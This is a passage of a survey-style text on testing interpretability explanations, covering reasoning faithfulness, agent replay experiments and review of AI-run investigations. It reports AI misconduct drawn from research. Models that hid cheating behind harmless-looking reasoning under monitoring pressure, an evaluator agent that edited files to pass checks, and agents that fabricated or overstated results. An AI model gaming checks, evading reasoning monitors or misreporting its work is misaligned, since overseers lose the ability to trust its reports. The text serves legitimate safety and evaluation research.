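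The best argument for relying on written reasoning is that hard tasks force models to use it. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, the text is part of the computation. The index gives some support for this because it tended to be higher on maths problems that needed more intermediate steps. Defenders add that even incomplete reasoning is useful for monitoring if a model that plans something harmful sometimes writes that down. Barez and colleagues cite research in which written reasoning revealed that agents were cheating on their tasks. However, when developers included such monitoring in the training reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

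This argument is convincing but incomplete, because reasoning can cause an answer and still leave out what shaped it. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 questions with a planted hint that made it more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they chose reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first few sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so no single sentence was responsible. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so it seems to have reconsidered less.

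A similar pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. Models in such studies almost never mention a candidate's race or gender. But differences in which statements appeared in the reasoning, such as that a candidate was overqualified, accounted on average for 77.5% of the effect of race and gender. This figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with hints.

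Written reasoning can show the steps a model took to reach its answer, but often not why it took them. It is a good source of hypotheses, which researchers can test by resampling or by editing the prompt.

### Replaying an agent from a decision

With an agent, the researcher also has to restore the environment. A test of whether the note led to the deletion could go as follows:

1. *Choose a decision.* Pick an action that matters and could plausibly have been different, such as the deletion at step 60.
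2. *Restore the state.* Return the files, databases, clock and random-number generators to how they were just before that action, and give the agent the same history.
3. *Replay without changes.* Check that the restored run behaves like the original.
4. *Change one observation.* Remove the word "obsolete" from the note, both in the agent's history and in the file itself.
5. *Compare the next action.* Sample it 30 times with each version of the note and compare how often the agent deletes the folder.
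6. *Compare the final result.* Let several runs from each version finish.

An edit's effect on the next action is tested before its effect on the final result because the first test takes less computation and is easier to interpret. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds the earlier part of a run fixed and edits only what the model sees at one decision, because full reruns can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. The final result can also hide a real effect. For example, without the word "obsolete", the agent might leave the folder alone at step 60 but still delete it at step 75 for another reason.

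Step 3 is easy to skip. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each snapshot five times and continued with fixed actions and no language model. The five copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once they included it, every replay matched the original run. The final score was the same in all cases, so checking only final scores wouldn't have revealed the problem.

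Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to edit an agent's history:

| Edit | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Correct a file name that the agent misread at step 4 | Whether the early mistake drives the later action |
| Change the source | Present the same note as a message from the user | Whether it matters who supplied the information |
| Add a placebo | Replace old steps with irrelevant text of the same length | Whether length alone changes the action |
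| Insert an error | Add a false note to a run that went well | Whether such a note can cause the deletion |

Changing the apparent source of a claim can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. In one cited experiment, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user or tool. The model then explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

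If an agent's mistake changed its files, correcting the mistake only in the history makes the history contradict the files, and the agent may be reacting to that contradiction. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to restart the run from before it happened.

Researchers can also replace the agent's action instead of what it observed. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step in a failed run and counts the step as responsible for the failure if any of them leads to success. This can give false positives because agents sometimes succeed on a retry even when the replacement doesn't help. If an agent would succeed on 20% of retries, five useless replacements would produce at least one success 67% of the time.

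*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) starts by resampling a decision without changing anything else, which shows how much the outcome varies by itself. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) build this control into the score, using a simulated retail office that they can restore exactly. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and the original agent then continues from there five times. The score is the success rate of these runs minus the success rate of five runs that repeat the agent's original action.

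On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from by themselves, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, though none of the differences between the models was statistically reliable. On existing benchmarks, where people or models have labelled the decisive step, always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time. That shortcut doesn't work in *ReplayRCA*, where forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. But a step where a failure can be repaired isn't necessarily the one that caused it, since an agent can recover at step 50 from a mistake it made at step 4.

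### Web agents that invent page elements

These tests show which observations or actions matter, but not what happens inside the model. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, a November 2026 case study by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, applied standard interpretability tools to an agent on live websites. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose from a list of the actions available on each page. In 300 tasks it took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box, which wasn't one of the available actions. There is no single correct action here, but software can check whether the chosen action is on the list.

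A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction as the model started to name the page element turned 85% of invented actions into valid ones and 7% of valid actions into invented ones. "Valid" means only that the action was on the list, so it could still be useless for the task.

When the researchers changed the format of the action list from JSON to a numbered list, the same steering fixed only 58% of invented actions. The reported percentages imply samples of about 41 and 31 invented actions, so the 27-point drop has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The drop still suggests that the direction depends partly on the format.

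The search for a circuit was less successful. Strengthening some attention heads and weakening some *feed-forward layers*, which process each token separately, fixed at most 8.9% of the inventions. An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't reveal any interpretable features behind them.

To find which part of the prompt mattered, Aghzal and colleagues added noise to different parts in cases where the model had written "Search". Noise in the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. Restoring the original activation in layer 27 raised the probability by 0.36. However, layer 27 is the model's last layer, which limits this result as it did in the earlier sycophancy experiment on Llama.

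The important input also varied from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could copy it from its history, so noise in the action list didn't change its choice.

Finally, Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent then invented an action in 38% of cases. By the next step, the two runs chose the same action only 28% of the time and were often on quite different pages. They conclude that activation patching between such runs isn't meaningful. This conclusion is right for later steps, but the 38% is still a useful result about the next action, since the two prompts differed only in the missing option.

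The case study covers one small model and one kind of failure. Its tools could predict the failure and often prevent it, but they couldn't explain why one list of actions leads the model to make something up and another doesn't.

### A misreported tool result

In the rigged-tool case from the last section, the NLA explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had relied on 491, an answer it had worked out earlier, instead of the tool's 492.

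Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with *attribution graphs*, which use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both, but more strongly to its earlier answer.

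NLAs and attribution graphs are likely to fail in different ways, so comparing them is a good check, but it supports only the account of where 491 came from. It doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the tool's result. One possible reason is that the system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, although it also instructed the model to report results accurately.

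Replays could test both parts of the explanation. If the model tends to report an answer it has already computed, it should report the tool's number when the sum is too hard to compute without the tool. If the security instruction is why the model didn't mention the discrepancy, the model should mention it more often when that instruction is removed.

### What remains hard to test

As with repeated facts in a context, changing one step at a time can miss causes that work together. If two files call the folder obsolete, removing either note alone wouldn't stop the deletion. *Causal Agent Replay* handles these cases with *Shapley values*, which average a step's effect over many combinations of the other steps. With 20 steps there are more than a million combinations, so researchers can test only a sample. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its creators have validated the method only on two artificial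 examples.

Agent runs are also hard to replay because they depend on the outside world. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on replay. A researcher can't unsend an email, and a shop's website may list different cars the next day. Saved copies of web pages help only until the agent clicks on something it didn't click on in the original run. Simulated environments avoid these problems, but the model may recognise the simulation as a test and behave differently. Exact replay may also be impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers, because the same request can give different outputs. The researcher then has to show that restored runs behave like the original on average, which takes many more samples.

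Compute limits all of these methods. The maths solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences takes roughly 30 million tokens for one solution. Testing every step of a long agent run would take far more compute, because each continuation also requires running the environment.

In their study of job candidates, Macar and colleagues used less compute by resampling only once from each sentence. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé and pooled sentences with similar meanings. This method gives the average effect of a type of statement, such as a claim that the candidate is overqualified, but it can't explain why the model rejected a particular candidate.

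## Reviewing a finished investigation

Suppose an AI agent investigates why a model sides with users in quarrels, and submits code, charts and a report concluding that four attention heads cause the behaviour. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so a reviewer can't check the conclusion against a known answer. One way to decide how far to trust the agent is to test it on circuits that human experts have already explained.

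### Comparing an agent with published experts

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits from published studies, including the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and it had to work out what each component does. It proposed hypotheses and tested them with tools such as activation patching and the logit lens, making about 14 tool calls per component. It then grouped components with similar roles. A GPT-5 judge matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the experts' descriptions for the same circuit.

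The agent seemed competitive with the experts, although it rarely matched them perfectly. But a simpler system did about as well. In that system, the same model read a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one pass, without being able to test its ideas. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or a score based only on the final description couldn't detect what they added.

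Some of the mismatches came from the experts' labels. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head might still behave as labelled on the earlier study's indirect object prompts, but the label is too broad as a general description. In another circuit, which tracks what each of several boxes contains, some heads that experts had labelled as fetching the right object didn't consistently do so either.

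The agent could also know the answers in advance. When asked about the indirect object circuit, Claude listed the exact heads and their roles without running any experiments. Its reports had given little sign of this knowledge, because during the analysis Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. Claude showed no sign of remembering the published answer for the box circuit, but it could guess a similar algorithm.

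Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing the experimental results for the indirect object circuit with randomly shuffled ones. An agent that recited the answer from memory would do just as well with shuffled results. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's performance, though it may have helped at the lower noise levels. This test doesn't need an expert answer, so a reviewer could give the agent shuffled results about the quarrels and see whether it still concludes that the same four heads are responsible.

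### Swapping components with the same description

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't rely on experts. If two attention heads do the same job, each should be able to take the other's place. A head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what it copies from them (OV). The test swaps each set between two heads and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

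$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The next step is to check whether heads in the same group are closer to one another than to heads in other groups. If $a$ is a head's average distance from the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group, its *silhouette score* is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, the score is 0.75. A score of zero means the head is equally close to both groups, and a negative score means it is closer to the other group.

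| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups (average) | One-pass system's groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on every circuit, which is some evidence that the test measures something real. On four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the experts' (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74). There was almost no relationship on Pythia-160M. The scores could help a researcher choose between repeated runs of an agent, since the runs varied a lot.

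Even the experts' scores are low, and on coloured objects they are barely above zero. The groups may be wrong, or the swap may be a poor test. A head moved to another layer receives inputs it never received in training, so two heads with the same role could fail the test. Two heads that hardly affect the output could pass even if their roles differ. The test also doesn't check the descriptions, so an agent that correctly groups four heads gets the same score even if it gives all four the same false description. Haklay and colleagues present the test only as a proof of concept.

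### Running the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) check the work behind a conclusion instead of comparing the conclusion with an expert's. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, is an AI agent that reads a project's plan, code, data and report, then reruns the experiments. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, including ten in which an agent had tried to replicate a published finding and ten by human researchers.

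In the remaining ten, an agent had investigated an open-ended question with no established circuit. These included how a model represents sarcasm, how it recognises a question it can't answer from the context, and why it struggles to write a specified number of words. The agent received the question and some possible methods, but had to come up with its own hypothesis.

| Criterion | What the evaluator checks |
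|---|---|
| Coherence | The conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, and the report justifies the main choices and gives the uncertainty |
| Reproducibility | The code runs and computes what the report describes, and a repeat of the experiment gives the same conclusions, with numbers within 5% |
| Generalisability | The finding holds for at least one new example and one new model, and any new method works on a similar task |

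The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report, which stops it from copying the conclusions.

Of the 30 projects, 80% failed at least one coherence check and over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. The reproducibility figure overstates the problem because a crashed code block counts as a failure, and agents often fixed the error in the next block. Poor reporting of uncertainty is more serious. None of the 20 agent projects reported uncertainty adequately, compared with 60% of the human projects.

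Some conclusions contradicted the evidence. One agent wrote that its result "strongly supports" the expected indirect object circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published finding. In the project on unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing a random one. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, so the error made the result look worse, but a reader of the report couldn't have known that.

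Three of the researchers also reviewed the projects by hand, one person per project. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the checks. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures they had found, and 51 they had missed. When it couldn't run the code, average agreement fell to about 45%.

The 51 extra failures probably overstate MechEvalAgent's advantage, because it ran three times on each project and a single failure was enough to fail a check. Some disagreements were also about interpretation, such as whether repeated code is redundant. The reviewers found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, an agent had reported a neuron's effect as if it applied to a whole set of multilingual tasks, but had measured it on a single translation task.

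An AI evaluator needs supervision too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, though its instructions forbade this. A good way to test an evaluator, described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), is to corrupt some claims in a finished report and see whether the evaluator can identify them from the research records. In that design, Claude models insert the errors and GPT-5.6 looks for them, so the evaluator isn't checking the work of its own model family.

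Evidence about how often agents misreport their work is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that started with marketable claims but gave them up as negative results came in. Subagents misrepresented results five times, but a supervising agent told to double-check their work caught every case. This evidence comes from only two projects, but it suggests a checking step is worth including.

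*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that stronger agents usually propose hypotheses grounded in evidence but fail when they try to validate them. It recommends keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers. These experiments matter because a clean report may be the last of many attempts.

Rerunning the code can't reveal every problem. If every quarrel in the dataset gives the user's side first, a second run will reproduce the misleading result. The generalisation check might not catch this either, since one new example is enough to pass. A reviewer should write new prompts that could distinguish the agent's explanation from competing ones.

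### A few selected successes

An honest, reproducible report can still mislead by showing only the examples that worked. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that used interpretability methods in genomics. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper, and its output matched a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time.

They found that 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method. Most reported only one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, usually without disclosing how many others the researchers had examined or whether any had failed. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, and only 2.81% tested an explanation with laboratory experiments.

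To show the risk, Zhou and colleagues applied five methods to models that predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The true binding sites were known for tens of thousands of sequences. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding pattern, the regions the methods highlighted in one model typically overlapped the true site by more than half. For two harder proteins, SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero in most sequences, but it was still easy to find a few successful examples for a paper.

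Low overlap with the binding site doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong about the model, because the model might predict binding from the general mix of DNA letters in the region. But the average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4, so a researcher who used only one could have reached a different conclusion by choosing another.

These percentages apply to genomics, but Barez and colleagues describe the same habit of choosing favourable examples in mechanistic interpretability. This is especially tempting with open-ended text, because among hundreds of replies a few will fit almost any story. If the report on quarrels quotes three striking replies, the reviewer should ask how many replies the agent read and how it chose those three. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting results for all the test cases and registering in advance which cases will be tested in the laboratory.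 Similarly, the reviewer could draw 50 quarrels at random before looking at any results.

### Testing whether an explanation helps people

Researchers can also test an explanation by giving it to people who have a task to do. Barez and colleagues suggest three tasks:

- *Predict the behaviour.* This is the simulatability test from earlier, with people as the predictors.
- *Find the cause of an error.* People see a faulty output and try to identify what caused it. Researchers record their accuracy and how long they take.
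- *Propose a fix.* People suggest a change to the model or prompt, and researchers try it.

Each task needs a comparison group that does not see the explanation. The participants should resemble the intended users, because an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may be useless to a doctor.

Few researchers run such studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested explanations with people. Their keyword search probably missed some studies, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Many of the studies they found were also weak. Some just asked people whether they thought a method was explainable, and others compared it with an obviously flawed alternative.

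Asking people's opinion of an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring what it helps them do. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had people judge whether a model's answers were correct when they couldn't check the answers themselves. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. Only a pair of arguments, one for the answer and one against it, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Reviewers of interpretability reports may also benefit from seeing the best case against an explanation, though this study didn't test that.

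A reviewer might also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct explanation because they dislike the model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that an explanation can accurately describe the reasoning behind a wrong answer.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends first testing people without any explanation to find out what they are missing. When it applied this idea to an earlier study of sentiment classification, it found that most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already work out. The transcript-only condition in CHIVE serves the same purpose for AI predictors.

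### When usefulness and truth come apart

A monitoring method can be useful even if no one understands why it works. In a case study in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a monitor of a model's reasoning worked, but seven activation-patching tests found no localised mechanism behind the behaviour it monitored. The mechanism may be spread out, or the tests may be too limited to detect it. In either case, the monitor's success isn't evidence for any particular explanation of how the model works internally.

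A successful fix can also give a false impression of understanding. If a developer edits the four heads from the report and the model stops siding with users, editing other heads might have worked just as well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case where edits seemed to show where a model's truthfulness is located, but the evidence disappeared when the researchers used the best possible edits instead of the usual ones. The paper also cites an earlier finding that causal tracing, which looks for the layer where a model stores a fact, doesn't reveal which layer is best to edit.

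An explanation can be true but of little use. A user who has a correct list of 26 attention heads and their roles still won't know whether to follow the model's advice. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) distinguish how understandable an explanation is from how faithful it is. They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not just with one another. They cite a benchmark in which these alternatives often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

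*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) makes such a comparison for agent failures. Using the same corrections, it compares ordinary fine-tuning with changing only the layers that a causal analysis had identified. On Qwen, the second method trained about a fifth as many parameters and worked nearly as well, with less damage to behaviour that should have stayed the same. But the results across five model families were too mixed to give a general rule.

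How accurate a reviewer should require an explanation to be depends on how people will use it. A developer who needs a filter for flattering replies can judge the filter by its error rate. But if the developer wants to argue that a model behaves well for the right reasons, a useful but false explanation would be dangerous, because it could fail in situations nobody has tested.

### A review checklist

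| Check | What a failure means for the claim |
|---|---|
| Could a specific result prove the claim wrong? | There is nothing to establish yet, and the researcher should restate the claim |
| Do the recorded results support the conclusion? | The claim is unsupported, even if it happens to be true |
| Can someone else repeat the result from the plan and code? | The claim is unverified, but not refuted |
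| Does the finding clearly beat the null controls? | The method may have produced the finding, so it isn't evidence about the model |
| Does the conclusion change when an AI investigator receives scrambled results? | The investigator may have remembered or guessed it, so its report adds little evidence |
| Does the report count all the cases, including failures? | The examples show that the pattern can occur, not that it is typical |
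| Does the finding hold on new prompts that could separate it from rival explanations? | If a prediction fails, the claim is wrong or too broad; if a rival fits equally well, the report should give both |
| Do people do better with the explanation than without it? | The explanation may still be true, but the researcher can't claim that it is useful |
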